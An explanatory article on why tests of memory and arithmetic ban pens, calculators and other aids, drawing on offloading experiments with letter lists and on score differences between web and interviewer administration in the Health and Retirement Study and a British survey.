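# Why calculators, pen and paper are banned when measuring unaided human performance

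## Why tests of mental ability forbid calculators, pen and paper

Tests of memory, arithmetic and reasoning usually forbid outside aids. An outside aid is anything beyond the test-taker's own mind that stores, computes or supplies part of the answer, such as a page of notes, a calculator, a search engine or an AI assistant. Unaided performance is what a person achieves without any of these. Clinicians measure it when they suspect a memory disorder, survey researchers when they study how thinking changes with age, and schools when they test mental arithmetic. AI researchers have recently begun measuring it too, because they need human scores to compare with their models' scores and must also decide whether to allow tools when they test the models.

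Adults who work with numbers or long lists normally have a pencil or a phone within reach, so banning them makes a test less like ordinary life. Whether the ban is still justified depends on what the examiner wants to learn from the score.

### What the score is for

Testing specialists call the ability they want to measure the construct. *Validity*, the first chapter of the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American profession's shared guidelines, gives mathematics achievement, general cognitive ability and self-esteem as examples. Examiners can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from answers. The inference can fail if the test leaves out part of the construct or if something unrelated to the construct affects the scores. The chapter calls the second problem construct-irrelevant variance. A mathematics test in difficult English has this problem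 because pupils who are still learning the language lose marks for their reading. A hidden calculator causes the same kind of error, but it raises scores instead of lowering them.

Many of these tests measure working memory, the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information over a few seconds. A person uses it to keep a telephone number in mind while looking for a pen. Writing the number down is an example of cognitive offloading, which means using a physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. Morrison and Richmond (2020), in *Offloading items from memory*, give grocery lists, calendar entries and working out a tip on a calculator as everyday examples. They also note that the usual tests of working memory capacity give people no opportunity to offload. These tests measure how many items a person can hold in mind, and the scores would not show this if people could write the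 items down.

Intelligence tests aim to measure maximum performance, the highest level a person can reach using only their own mind. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* (Scherrer, Petry and colleagues, 2025) lists threats to the validity of such tests in both directions. Low motivation and bad circumstances pull a score below the person's best, while drugs and cheating raise it artificially. An examiner may therefore shut a window to block traffic noise, but may not lend a pencil or calculator, which could raise the score above what the person can do unaided.

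Standardised conditions give every test-taker the same content, rules of administration and scoring. DePascale and Gong (2020), in *Comparability of Individual Students’ Scores on the “Same Test”*, describe these as the pillars of large-scale testing throughout the twentieth century. Test designers relied on them to control error and to keep irrelevant factors from distorting what people infer from a score. Scherrer and colleagues define cheating as intentional behaviour that violates standardised conditions and undermines fairness and validity. Whether using a calculator counts as cheating therefore depends on the conditions set for the exam.

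### How examiners word the rule

The Brief Test of Adult Cognition by Telephone, or BTACT, is a set of short memory and reasoning tasks that an interviewer reads out over the phone. The interviewer cannot see the participant's hands, so everything depends on the instructions. These forbid paper and pencil and suggest that participants close their eyes. Closed eyes cut out distraction and help a person concentrate, but they store nothing, whereas a pencil keeps the words or digits on the participant's behalf. (Closed eyes also make it rather hard to write.)

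ARIC, a long-running American study of heart disease, has its telephone examiners record a reason whenever they stop a test early. Along with refusal, a poor connection and interruptions, the form lists "inappropriate aid", such as using a clock or calendar or writing down answers. A calendar helps only with questions about the date, so what counts as an aid depends on the question.

The Wechsler scales, a widely used family of intelligence tests given one-on-one, include subtests that examinees must do in their heads. In Digit Span, the examinee hears a string of digits and repeats it, then in later parts puts the digits into a different order. In Arithmetic, the examinee solves word problems without pencil or paper and answers aloud within a time limit. *Measurement of Working Memory on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale* (Harrison, Beal and colleagues, 2024) describes both as core parts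 of the working memory index in the adult scale's fourth edition. The fifth edition, which has since replaced it, has seven working memory subtests, according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"*.

Pearson, which publishes the adult scale, gives examiners extra instructions for testing by video link. They must time Arithmetic with a stopwatch, and they may not repeat a Digit Span trial unless a technical fault kept the examinee from hearing it. Hearing the digits again would help much as a written note would, by supplying digits the examinee had forgotten. In *How to administer the WISC–V UK via telepractice and remote administration* (2020), Pearson tells examiners testing children at home to have other applications closed, phones and smart speakers out of the room, and the parent gone once the equipment works. The stated reason for removing the devices is to prevent distraction, but this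 also removes a calculator and a search engine.

The rules allow a child to lighten the mental load by muttering the numbers or silently moving their lips while working. According to Pearson's answers to common questions about the *Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children Fifth Edition*, this may be a sign that the child is near the limit of their capacity, so it is worth noting by the examiner.

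### What an aid does to the score

Suppose that in an Arithmetic problem, three pencils cost 40 cents and the examinee has to find the cost of twelve. The examinee must remember three numbers, see that twelve is four times three, remember the four and multiply it by 40. Paper removes the need to remember the numbers, and a calculator does the division and multiplication. An AI assistant can do everything, including deciding which operations to perform. The answer is 160 cents in every case, but the examinee does less of the work with each successive aid.

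An aid can replace the ability being tested. When the task is to repeat digits backwards, anyone with pencil and paper can write the digits down and read them from right to left. The *Validity* chapter makes the general point with the example of mathematical reasoning, where it matters whether test-takers reason about the material or follow a standard algorithm that happens to fit the items. For some constructs, the chapter adds, the method is irrelevant and only the correct solution counts. A ban on aids makes sense when the method is part of what the examiner wants to measure.

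It isn't always clear which ability the ban helps to measure, because a task done without pencil and paper can still depend on skills other than memory. Harrison and colleagues analysed the records of 605 college and university students in Ontario and found that Arithmetic scores tracked measured mathematical skill more closely than Digit Span scores did. They also cite an earlier analysis in which Arithmetic had a loading of 0.54 on fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and only 0.28 on short-term memory, where Digit Span had 0.85. A student who is weak at sums can therefore appear to have a poor memory, so Harrison and colleagues advise clinicians to substitute another subtest for Arithmetic when they assess young adults for conditions such as learning disabilities.

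An aid can also push scores to the ceiling, the top of the scale. If the longest list in a memory test has ten letters, a person who can remember six and another who can remember nine will both report ten when given a pen. No statistical correction can recover the difference the examiner wanted to measure from two identical scores. The size of the benefit also depends on how much room the task leaves for improvement. Morrison and Richmond found that offloading helped particularly with longer lists, and they cite earlier work in which people whose scores were already at ceiling wrote things down anyway, without benefit.

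When only some people use aids, the examiner can't reliably compare their scores. If two people each report eight digits correctly, one from memory and the other from written notes, they get the same score even though their abilities may differ greatly. The examiner can't tell from the answer sheet who used notes.

### A model of undeclared help

A one-line model is enough to show how much damage this can do:

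score = ability + (aid used, 0 or 1) × gain

Let ability have a standard deviation of 1, so that the gain is in the same units, and let half the test-takers use the aid, independently of their ability. An on-off variable that is on half the time has a variance of one quarter. The aid therefore adds gain²/4 to the variance of the scores and adds nothing to their covariance with ability, which stays at 1. It follows that

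correlation between score and ability = 1 / √(1 + gain²/4)

With a gain of 1, the correlation between ability and scores is 1/√1.25, or 0.89. With a gain of 2, it is 1/√2, or 0.71, so ability accounts for only half of the variance in scores.

A correlation of 0.89 may be high enough for roughly ranking a large group, but it is less adequate for decisions about individuals. If ability is normally distributed, a randomly chosen aid user outscores a randomly chosen non-user 76% of the time when the aid raises scores by one standard deviation, and 92% of the time when it raises them by two. If the two groups have the same average ability, the figure should be 50%.

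Aids can also create false differences between groups. Suppose two groups have the same average ability, but half of one group and nobody in the other uses an aid. If the aid raises a person's score by one standard deviation, the first group's mean will be half a standard deviation higher. A larger sample would only measure this false gap more precisely. The same problem can arise when the same people are tested twice, first with an interviewer listening and later alone at a computer, where some may use the aid. The gap then looks like an improvement in their ability.

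The correlation of 0.71 depends heavily on the assumption that use of the aid is independent of ability. If the gain stays at 2 and ability still follows a bell curve, but only the weaker half of the test-takers use the aid, the correlation falls to about 0.32, because the aid cancels much of the difference that the test should reveal. If only the stronger half use it, the correlation is about 0.95, although the aid exaggerates the gap between strong and weak. To judge how inaccurate the scores are, an examiner therefore needs to know who cheated, as well as how many people did and how much they gained.

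### One rule for everybody

In the model, every score equals ability if no test-takers have help, and ability plus the same constant if all of them do. In both cases, the correlation between scores and ability is 1, and groups of equal ability have equal mean scores. Scores can become misleading when only some test-takers have help. If having help is independent of ability, the correlation falls most when exactly half of them have it.

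DePascale and Gong make a similar argument about school testing. They imagine the same test given under two sets of rules. One has strict time limits and few special arrangements, while the other gives students as much time as they need and a wide choice of arrangements. Scores are probably not comparable across the two. Neither set of rules is wrong, though, and whether scores are comparable within each depends on what people want to infer from them. Scherrer and colleagues want evidence of measurement invariance before anyone compares averages across two such conditions. Measurement invariance means that the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both.

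If an examiner merely allows calculators, some people will bring one and others won't, so the scores will still mix aided and unaided performance. To make conditions uniform, the examiner has to supply the calculators and make sure everyone can use them.

Even then, the model makes allowing aids look better than it is, because it assumes everyone gains equally. Real aids help some people more than others. A research summary from NAGB, the board that oversees the American national school assessment, reports that calculators help on some mathematics items and get in the way on others. At the extreme, an aid raises everyone to the same level, and the scores then carry no information about ability. In less extreme cases, scores reflect a mix of unaided ability and skill with the tool. An exam that allows calculators can still be a good measure of whether pupils know which operation to perform,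 but not of whether they can carry it out themselves.

Rules for testing candidates with disabilities distinguish between help that changes the construct, meaning the ability being tested, and help that does not. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, quote the *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing* on accommodations, which are adjustments that leave the construct unchanged, so that scores with and without them are comparable enough to pool. Braille and large type on a mathematics test are examples. AERA's briefing on the *Standards* reserves the word "modification" for changes that alter the construct and may make scores non-comparable. Rodriguez and Thurlow also describe a check from 1994, under which an accommodation may be hard to defend if candidates without a disability would benefit from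 it too. Later researchers relaxed this, accepting that everyone might gain a little so long as those with disabilities gained more. Pencil and paper in a digit-memory test would fail the original check, because they help nearly anyone who has more digits to remember than their memory can hold.

Pearson publishes arithmetic tests both with and without writing. The supplement to its children's intelligence scale includes a Written Arithmetic subtest and other adaptations that reduce the demands on working memory, mental calculation and similar abilities. Examiners use these adaptations to find out why a child did badly, but may not substitute them for standard subtests when computing the full-scale IQ. A child who fails the spoken problems but solves the written ones may well understand the arithmetic but forget the numbers while working. The examiner can draw that conclusion only because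 each score comes from known conditions.

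## A memory experiment with and without pen and paper

Risko and Dunn (2015), in *Storing information in-the-world*, measured how much a pen adds to a memory score by testing the same people with and without one. Participants listened to lists of two, four, six, eight or ten letters and typed each list back in order. In one part of the experiment, they could write the letters down as they heard them and look at their notes while typing. In the other, they had only their memory.

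People wrote more often as the lists got longer. Writing improved accuracy on lists of four or more letters and made no difference on lists of two. People who did worse without notes also tended to write more when they could, but Risko and Dunn had a small sample and were cautious about this link.

Morrison and Richmond repeated the experiment as a registered report. In a registered report, researchers submit their predictions and analysis plan to a journal before they collect data, which makes it hard to pick whichever analysis gives the result they like.

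### How the replication worked

Morrison and Richmond tested 130 undergraduates at two American universities and kept the data from 114. Most of the others either didn't meet the language and vision requirements or had trouble with the instructions.

For each list, a computer showed how many letters were coming, then played them at about one per second. All the letters were consonants, which made the lists hard to turn into words. When the screen showed "REPORT", the student said the letters aloud in order. An experimenter stayed in the room, recorded the answer and noted whether the student had written anything.

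Each student heard 30 lists with no writing allowed and 30 with a pen and paper that they could use or ignore. Half the students started with the pen and half without, so that practice and tiredness would not favour either condition. Afterwards they took two standard tests of working memory. In one they remembered letters while solving simple sums, and in the other they remembered locations on a grid while judging whether patterns were symmetrical.

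A student got credit for a list only if every letter was correct and in the right place. Someone who heard QHLBXT and said QDLBXT scored zero for that list. This is a harsh rule, but Morrison and Richmond saw a similar pattern when they gave partial credit.

### Results by list length

For each list length, Morrison and Richmond compared each student's accuracy on the lists they chose to write down with their accuracy when writing was forbidden. They expressed the difference as *d*, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. The gain in the earlier score model is also in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.48 means that the average score with writing is higher than about 93% of the scores without it.

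| Letters in the list | Students who wrote at least once (of 114) | Effect of writing (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 69 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 101 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 105 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 108 | 1.31 |

Writing gave no clear advantage on lists of four letters and a large one on lists of six or more. On two-letter lists, students did worse when they wrote the letters down, which Morrison and Richmond had not predicted. They suggest that writing takes a little attention away from listening, and that this lowers scores only when writing has no benefit to outweigh it.

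These comparisons cover only students who chose to write. Just over a third of the sample ever wrote down a two-letter list, and those students may be unusual in other ways. They also decided which lists to write down. So we can't tell from the figures exactly what would happen if an examiner gave a randomly chosen person a pen and made them use it.

In *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist (2025) ran the same task with 158 students and reported averages for all of them, whether or not they wrote anything down.

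| Letters in the list | Lists written down when paper was available | Accuracy with paper available | Accuracy without paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 99% | 97% |
| 4 | 37% | 91% | 92% |
| 6 | 78% | 85% | 35% |
| 8 | 94% | 80% | 7% |
| 10 | 97% | 68% | 1% |

Chiappe and colleagues describe accuracy as the proportion of letters reported correctly, but a figure of 1% at ten letters makes sense only if they counted whole lists. The paper condition always came first, so tiredness may have lowered the scores without paper, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 80% to 7%. At two letters, having paper helped very slightly, so the disadvantage that Morrison and Richmond saw at that length may not be general.

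The ban makes little difference on lists of two or four letters, because nearly everyone gets them right. It matters a great deal at six letters, where students without paper got about a third of the lists right. This leaves room for people with good and bad memories to score differently, and allowing paper can remove much of that difference.

If the examiner allows paper for lists of ten letters, nearly every correct answer comes from a note, and a student's score depends mainly on whether they took notes and how well. Without paper, a test at this length is also nearly useless, because almost everybody fails. A memory test therefore needs both a ban on notes and lists close to the limit of what the people taking it can remember.

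Morrison and Richmond's data partly support this account. On lists of six or more letters, students who used the pen more often gained more from having it, while their working memory scores did not help predict the gain. But the two measures together explained only about 15% of the variation in gains, so other factors must also have mattered. One may be the quality of the notes. Risko and Dunn traced about two-thirds of the errors on written lists to wrong or incomplete copying, and the rest to mistakes in reporting what was on the page. With paper, a ten-letter memory test therefore measures how accurately people write down what they hear more than how well they remember it.

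### Who chooses to write

Students with weaker memories did not write noticeably more often, although Morrison and Richmond had expected them to, as Risko and Dunn had found. The correlation between accuracy without paper and frequency of writing was −0.01, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that writing always increased as accuracy fell. Scores on the two working memory tests did not predict how often students wrote either.

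The failed replication doesn't rule out a weak relationship. Morrison and Richmond chose a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. With 114 people, a result of −0.01 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.20 to 0.17. Chiappe and colleagues found a correlation of −0.15 across all lengths, which lies within that range and fell just short of statistical significance.

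Chiappe and colleagues argued that an overall correlation could hide a relationship at intermediate lengths. Few people need paper for two letters and almost everyone needs it for ten, so differences in memory should affect the decision to write mostly in between. They found a correlation of −0.20 at six letters, the only one that remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The argument is sensible, but the evidence is thin, because the correlations at eight and ten letters were nearly as strong, at −0.18 and −0.16. Even a correlation of −0.20 means memory accounts for only 4% of the variation in how often people write.

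Richmond, Burnett and colleagues (2024), in *Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading*, found no relationship between students' working memory and how often they chose to take notes. They gave 208 students an online version of the task with lists of up to eight letters. Typed notes were first forbidden, then compulsory, then optional, so the students had tried the task both ways before they could choose. They had also received feedback after every list.

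Recent experience seems to affect how much people write down more than memory does. Chiappe and colleagues gave some students practice lists of two, four and six letters and others practice lists of six, eight and ten. When writing was later optional, 24% of those with the harder practice wrote down every list, compared with 6% of those with the easier practice. The extra writing was on lists of two and four letters, where it was hardly needed, and it didn't improve overall accuracy. *Get the unbalance right*, a 2026 paper on offloading, cites a review that similarly found that people set more reminders than they need, and set more if they were previously allowed to. An examiner who permits notes during a warm-up may therefore see more note-taking later.

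### Correcting an aided score

An examiner who discovers that some people took notes during a memory test may want to estimate what they would have scored without notes. The right correction depends on whether Risko and Dunn or Morrison and Richmond were right about who takes notes.

If note-taking is unrelated to memory, the note-takers and the others have the same average ability. The gap between their average scores then estimates what the notes added, and the examiner can subtract it from the note-takers' scores. This at least makes the group averages comparable.

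If people with weak memories take more notes, the same subtraction leaves the note-takers' scores too high. Suppose notes add 30 points, but the people who take them would have scored 10 points lower than the others without them. The observed gap is then 20 points, and subtracting 20 from the note-takers' scores makes the two groups look equal when their unaided scores would differ by 10. To find the right correction, the examiner would need to know how memory affects the decision to take notes, and can't learn this from scores that the notes have already changed.

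Like the earlier score model, both versions of the correction assume that everyone gains the same amount. Morrison and Richmond found no link between working memory and the gain from writing, but Richmond and colleagues found that people with weaker working memory gained more. When notes were compulsory, the correlation between working memory and gain was −0.34 at six letters and −0.15 at eight. When notes were optional, the figures were −0.23 and −0.16. The feedback and the earlier practice with notes may explain why the two studies disagree. Richmond and colleagues also excluded 23 people who did worse with compulsory notes than without any on at least one of the study's two tasks, which probably made notes look somewhat more helpful than they are. (They excluded another 36 for admitting that they had cheated, a common worry with tests taken at home.)

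When notes help some students more than others, subtracting the average gain does not restore the real differences in memory. Suppose one student gets 70% of six-letter lists right from memory and 90% with notes, while another gets 10% from memory and 80% with notes. If the average gain in the class is 50 points, subtracting it gives them 40% and 30%. The adjusted scores differ by 10 points instead of the real 60, even though the examiner knew that both students took notes and knew the average gain exactly.

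Morrison and Richmond could study these questions because an experimenter sat in the room and recorded every use of the pen. An examiner who relies on people to follow the rule usually has much less information, so preventing note-taking is far easier than correcting for it.

### Effects that last after the notes are gone

People who can rely on an outside record may remember less of what is in it. This is a problem if an examiner lets people write during a test and takes the paper away before a final memory question.

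Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, tested this with a copying task on a tablet. In each round, students copied an arrangement of 12 pictures, but they could see only the original or their copy at any one time. They could memorise many pictures at each look, or rely less on memory by going back to the original more often. For half of the 172 students in the first experiment, the original took two seconds to appear. This delay reduced the average number of looks at the original from 3.6 to 2.3 per round.

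Students without the delay looked back at the original more and worked faster, taking 49 seconds per round compared with 55 for the others after subtracting the enforced waits. The two groups were about equally accurate. But in a surprise memory test afterwards, students without the delay put an average of 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for those with the delay. Grinschgl and colleagues checked statistically whether the delay might have helped by giving students time to rehearse. They found that the number of looks, and other signs of how much students relied on the original, explained most of the difference.

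In a second experiment, with eight pictures per round, students who knew that a memory test was coming looked back less and remembered more than those who didn't. But even among students who knew, those without the delay remembered less, correctly placing 5.2 pictures compared with 6.3 for those with it.

In a third experiment, Grinschgl and colleagues let some students copy only one picture per look, so they had to go back to the original at least 12 times. Those who did not expect a test later placed only 1.8 of the 12 pictures on average. Those who expected one placed 4.2, close to the 4.7 and 5.2 of two groups who could look back as often as they liked. A warning therefore made up for most of the loss when students had to rely heavily on the original. It had not done so when students chose how much to rely on it, and Grinschgl and colleagues could only speculate about why.

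In the doctoral dissertation *On the effects of external support on memory and metamemory*, Kelly (2024) attributes such losses to reduced effort, since people who expect to have outside support try less hard to memorise. If so, an examiner who wants to measure unaided memory has to tell people that notes are forbidden before they start learning the material. If the examiner took the notes away just before the questions, the test would measure how much people remember when they had expected to rely on notes.

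Paper can also affect what people believe about their own memory. Chiappe and colleagues asked their students to rate their short-term memory from 1 to 7 after each condition. The average rating was 3.7 after the condition with paper and 2.7 after the one without. The ratings after the paper condition were almost unrelated to how well the students had done in it. Some students may have been thinking of the lists they remembered without writing, so the higher rating was not necessarily an illusion. Still, a clinician who asks a patient how good their memory is may get a different answer if the patient has just been using a notebook.

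## A national survey of ageing moves from telephone to web

The Health and Retirement Study has followed Americans over 50 since 1992. The University of Michigan runs it and interviews roughly 20,000 people every two years about their health, work, money and families. The interviews include short tests of memory and reasoning, which researchers use to estimate how common dementia is and how thinking changes with age.

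For most of the study's history, an interviewer gave these tests by telephone or in the person's home. In 2018 the study began offering some people the main survey on the web, which is cheaper, but nobody listens or watches while the person answers. Scores were higher on the web. Survey researchers call this a mode effect, meaning a difference in scores caused by how people take a test. One possible cause is that people answering on the web used a pencil or calculator.

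### Serial sevens with nobody watching

In serial sevens, a person subtracts 7 from 100, then subtracts 7 from each result, five times in all. The correct answers are 93, 86, 79, 72 and 65. After each answer the interviewer asks "And 7 from that?" without repeating the number, so the person has to remember 93 while working out 86. Each subtraction earns a point if it is correct given the previous answer. Someone who says 92, 85, 78, 71 and 64 has made one mistake and scores four.

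Almost anyone with a pencil and a calculator should get full marks. An interviewer in the room would notice either one, and an interviewer on the telephone might hear something suspicious.

In the Health and Retirement Study's *HRS 2020* (2020) questionnaire, interviewers must record after the subtractions, and again after a delayed memory test, whether the person definitely used an aid, may have used one, or gave no reason for suspicion. The web version skips both questions and doesn't ask respondents whether they used an aid. Neither script forbids paper or calculators for the subtractions, so people who use them at home may not know that they are doing anything wrong. Most people would probably hesitate to take out a calculator in front of an interviewer.

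### The same people in 2012, 2013 and 2014

Before 2018, the study ran smaller web surveys in the years between its main interviews. The 2013 web survey included several of the usual tests. *Measuring Cognition in a Multi-mode Context* (McClain, Ofstedal and Couper, 2018) compares people's scores on that survey with their own scores from interviews a year earlier and a year later. Using the same people matters because those who answer web surveys tend to be younger and better educated than those who don't.

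The comparison covered 4,223 people aged 50 to 80, of whom 2,113 had serial sevens scores from all three years. About half of these had a telephone interview in 2012 and an in-person one in 2014, and the rest had them in the reverse order. In the table, the lower figure in each range is for in-person interviews and the higher for telephone interviews.

| Serial sevens | 2012, interviewer | 2013, web | 2014, interviewer |
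|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 | 4.05–4.12 | 4.43 | 4.07–4.20 |
| People with a perfect score | 54–58% | 68% | 54–58% |
| Average time in seconds | 35–38 | 69 | 35–38 |

The average rose by about a third of a point on the web and then fell most of the way back. Ageing can't explain the rise. Practice is also unlikely to explain it, because the study had used serial sevens for years before 2012, and any benefit from practice should have lasted into 2014.

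Individual scores followed the same pattern. Between 2012 and 2013, 34% of people improved by at least a point and 18% got worse. Between 2013 and 2014, 18% improved and 32% got worse. When McClain and colleagues left out the 2013 web survey and compared 2012 with 2014, 26% had improved and 24% had got worse.

They also used a statistical model to group people by how their scores changed over the three years. Only 15% were in a group whose scores rose and then fell substantially, while scores in the other two groups hardly changed. A small number of people using calculators would produce this pattern. But more than half of the sample already had a perfect score in 2012 and could not have improved, so any change that made the test easier would also have helped only a minority.

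### Why the correlations matter more than the averages

As in the earlier score model, an equal gain for everybody would leave the correlations unchanged, and researchers could simply subtract it.

Scores from the two interviewer sessions had a correlation of 0.52, while web and interviewer scores had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.31. If anything, the web correlations should have been higher, because the web session was only a year from each interview, whereas the interviews were two years apart. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common, which is 27% for the two interviewer sessions and 5% to 10% for web and interviewer.

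Some of this loss comes from the ceiling on the scores, which two-thirds of people reached on the web, but that is probably not the whole explanation. Correlations also fell on a test of verbal analogies, such as "Mother is to Daughter as Father is to…", where average scores were well below the maximum. The correlation was 0.63 between interviewer sessions and 0.33 to 0.44 between web and interviewer sessions.

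Aid use unrelated to ability can't explain the loss either. In the earlier score model, if half the people used an aid and the average rose by as much as it did here, a correlation of 0.52 would fall only to about 0.50. If 15% used one and each gained much more, it would fall to about 0.44. If aids caused the loss, they must mostly have helped people who would otherwise have scored low.

Results from the study's numeracy test support the same conclusion. One question is how much each of five winners gets from a two-million-dollar lottery prize. The correlation between numeracy and serial sevens scores was 0.27 on the web in 2013, compared with 0.40 by telephone and 0.51 in person in 2014. If some web respondents had used a calculator for both tests regardless of their ability, both of their scores would have risen, which should have strengthened the correlation.

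The lower correlations affect research on who does well in old age. *Measuring Cognition in a Multi-Mode Context* (Ofstedal, McClain and Couper, 2021), a later presentation of the same work, examined 54 regression coefficients. Each measured how strongly a characteristic such as age or education predicted a test score when other characteristics were held constant. The web results differed substantively from the interviewer results for 18 of the coefficients.

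With an interviewer, people with more education or higher incomes did better on serial sevens, and Hispanic people scored lower than white people. None of these differences appeared on the web. A researcher who had only the web data might conclude that education is unrelated to working memory in later life. Subtracting a third of a point from every score would not change this conclusion.

### A randomised comparison in 2018

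Ofstedal and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison from 2012 to 2014. Everyone took the web test in 2013, so in principle something else about that year could have raised the scores. The people compared were also healthier, better educated and better at the tests than the study's full sample.

A randomised experiment in 2018 dealt with the first problem. *Mode Effects on Cognitive Functioning Assessments in the Health and Retirement Study* (Faul, Domingue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the study identified about 3,700 people suitable for a web survey, mainly because they had previously reported having internet access. It randomly assigned 60% of them to the web and kept the rest as a telephone comparison group. The study telephoned people who didn't respond on the web. According to Ofstedal and colleagues, 62% of the web group answered online and another 19% by telephone.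 Nearly a quarter of the web group's interviews were therefore done by telephone, so a simple comparison of the two groups would understate the effect of the web.

Domingue, McCammon and colleagues (2023) found in *The Mode Effect of Web-Based Surveying* that web respondents scored higher in 2018 than matched telephone respondents. The web group's scores had also risen much more since 2016, and then fell more by 2020. Web respondents did better on every item, with the largest gaps on serial sevens and numeracy.

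The web had less effect on most other parts of the survey. *Data quality and response distributions in a mixed-mode survey* (2022) used the same experiment to compare answers about health, finances and expectations for the future, and found some differences between the web and telephone groups, most of them small. Neither a calculator nor extra time to think would help someone answer whether they own their home or feel healthy, so this contrast doesn't show which of the two raised the test scores.

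### Whether aids caused the higher scores

Nobody observed whether web respondents in the 2018 experiment used calculators, though the results look suspicious because serial sevens and numeracy are the tests on which a calculator helps most. Web respondents could also read the questions instead of hearing them, take their time, and make mistakes without a stranger listening. McClain and colleagues say it's unclear which method is more accurate. Nervousness in front of an interviewer may push scores below people's true ability, while people answering alone may use aids that raise their scores above it.

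People took nearly twice as long over serial sevens on the web, which would fit with writing down each answer. But the extra time doesn't prove they did, because reading and typing also take time. The verbal analogies took longer online too, at an average of 149 seconds compared with 76 to 97 seconds with an interviewer.

A better check is to look for higher web scores on tests where aids should make little difference. The study's number-series test asks people to fill in a missing number, as in "2 4 6 blank". Interviewers tell people to write the numbers down, so paper is part of the test in both conditions, although McClain and colleagues had no record of how many people did this. Average scores still rose by about 7.5 points between the 2012 interviews and the 2013 web survey. They rose by about 7 points on verbal analogies, where a calculator doesn't help.

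The tests use different scales, but dividing each gain by the standard deviation of the 2012 scores makes them comparable. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations for serial sevens, 0.30 for number series and 0.28 for verbal analogies. Some of the verbal gain may be due to practice, because the study first used that test in 2012. Even so, it seems web scores can rise this much without pencils or calculators. People could have searched online or asked someone else in the house, but such help would be unlikely to add similar amounts to all three tests.

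In the 2013 web survey, people heard ten words and picked them out of a list of 20 on the screen. This is easier than recalling them, so the jump in perfect scores from under 2% to 27% is weak evidence that people used aids. In 2018, web respondents saw the words one at a time and typed them from memory. If many people had written the words down, the web group's average should have risen considerably, as it did for Morrison and Richmond's students with long lists of letters. But Ofstedal and colleagues report that, in early results, the web and telephone groups had similar averages. Scores in the web group were more spread out, so a few people may have taken notes, but widespread note-taking seems unlikely.

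A British survey comes closer to isolating the effect of the interviewer. *The Effect of Online and Mixed-Mode Measurement of Cognitive Ability* (Al Baghal, 2017) compared people who took a set of tests online with people who took them at home on an interviewer's laptop. The interviewer turned the laptop round so that this second group could answer by themselves. Both groups saw the same screens, so a difference in display could not explain a difference in scores.

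Web respondents answered an average of 6.91 out of 8 reasoning and numeracy questions correctly. The average was 6.08 for people offered only an interview, and 5.57 for people who were offered the web but were interviewed instead. This last group was much older than the web respondents, but a gap remained when Al Baghal adjusted for age, education, internet use and other characteristics. The groups had also done about equally well on serial sevens four years earlier, when everyone had an interviewer.

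The gap was much wider on a test of memory for digits. Among web respondents, 36% reproduced a nine-digit number, compared with 14% of those offered only an interview and 8% of the other interview group. The number stayed on the screen for nine seconds, long enough to copy it down. Copying seems a simpler explanation for so large a difference than nervousness, which might make someone miss a digit or two. Al Baghal could not tell whether copying or nervousness was responsible, and the adjustments may have missed some characteristic of people who choose the web.

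The British correlations resemble the American ones. Earlier serial sevens scores correlated at 0.46 with later reasoning and numeracy scores when an interviewer was present both times, and at 0.28 when the later test was on the web.

If people use aids when nobody can see them, telephone scores should be slightly higher than in-person scores too. Smith (2024), in *Shifting of Cognitive Assessments Between Face-to-Face and Telephone Administration*, found slightly higher telephone scores for memory and calculation among 6,825 people aged 65 to 79 in the 2014 interviews. On other items, people did slightly worse by telephone. All the differences were small. McClain and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between telephone and in-person scores on serial sevens, and in their sample, people interviewed in person in 2014 did slightly better on word recall.

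Gatz, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Cognitive Impairment Among Older Participants in a Nationally Representative Internet Panel*, tested 925 people aged 50 and over by telephone and on the web, using items from the Health and Retirement Study. Neither method consistently gave higher scores, but the correlations between web and telephone versions of the same items were again only modest. A change in people's ranking is therefore a more consistent finding than a rise in the average score.

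The evidence suggests that some people used aids, most clearly when memorising digits in the British survey. It doesn't show that aids caused most of the gain on serial sevens, because scores rose about as much on tests where aids were of little use. Even without supervising people by webcam, the study could ask web respondents whether they used aids. Some would presumably lie, but 36 of Richmond and colleagues' students admitted to cheating when tested at home.

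A Chinese survey modelled on the American one does record aid use. *The association between the diversity of online activities on smartphones*, a paper based on its data, halves the serial sevens score of anyone who used paper, a pen or another aid. This penalises aid use but doesn't recover the unaided score, since everyone who gets five with a calculator ends up with 2.5, whatever they would have scored without it. Researchers can at least use the record to analyse people who used no aid separately.

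### Hidden help and the diagnosis of impairment

Researchers often combine the study's tests into a score out of 27. *Childhood adversity and cognitive impairment in later life* describes the scoring, which gives up to 20 points for recalling ten words immediately and again later, five for serial sevens and two for counting backwards. A score of 0 to 6 indicates dementia, 7 to 11 indicates impairment without dementia, and 12 or more is normal. These categories are for research, and a doctor would want more evidence before making a diagnosis. Researchers still use them, and *Associations of perceived neighborhood factors and Alzheimer's disease polygenic score with cognition* applies them to data from as late as 2020.

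Suppose a woman recalls four words immediately and three later, counts backwards correctly, and gets two of five subtractions right. Her total is 11, so researchers would classify her as impaired. If she uses a calculator, she gets all five subtractions right and scores 14, which is in the normal range.

Domingue and colleagues suggest raising the highest web score that counts as impaired from 11 to 12, because the web version is easier. This may give a better estimate of how many people are impaired, but the woman with the calculator still counts as normal, and a man who scores 12 on the web without help now counts as impaired. That may be correct if the web made the test easier for him in other ways, but if it didn't, he counts as impaired only because the web raised other people's scores.

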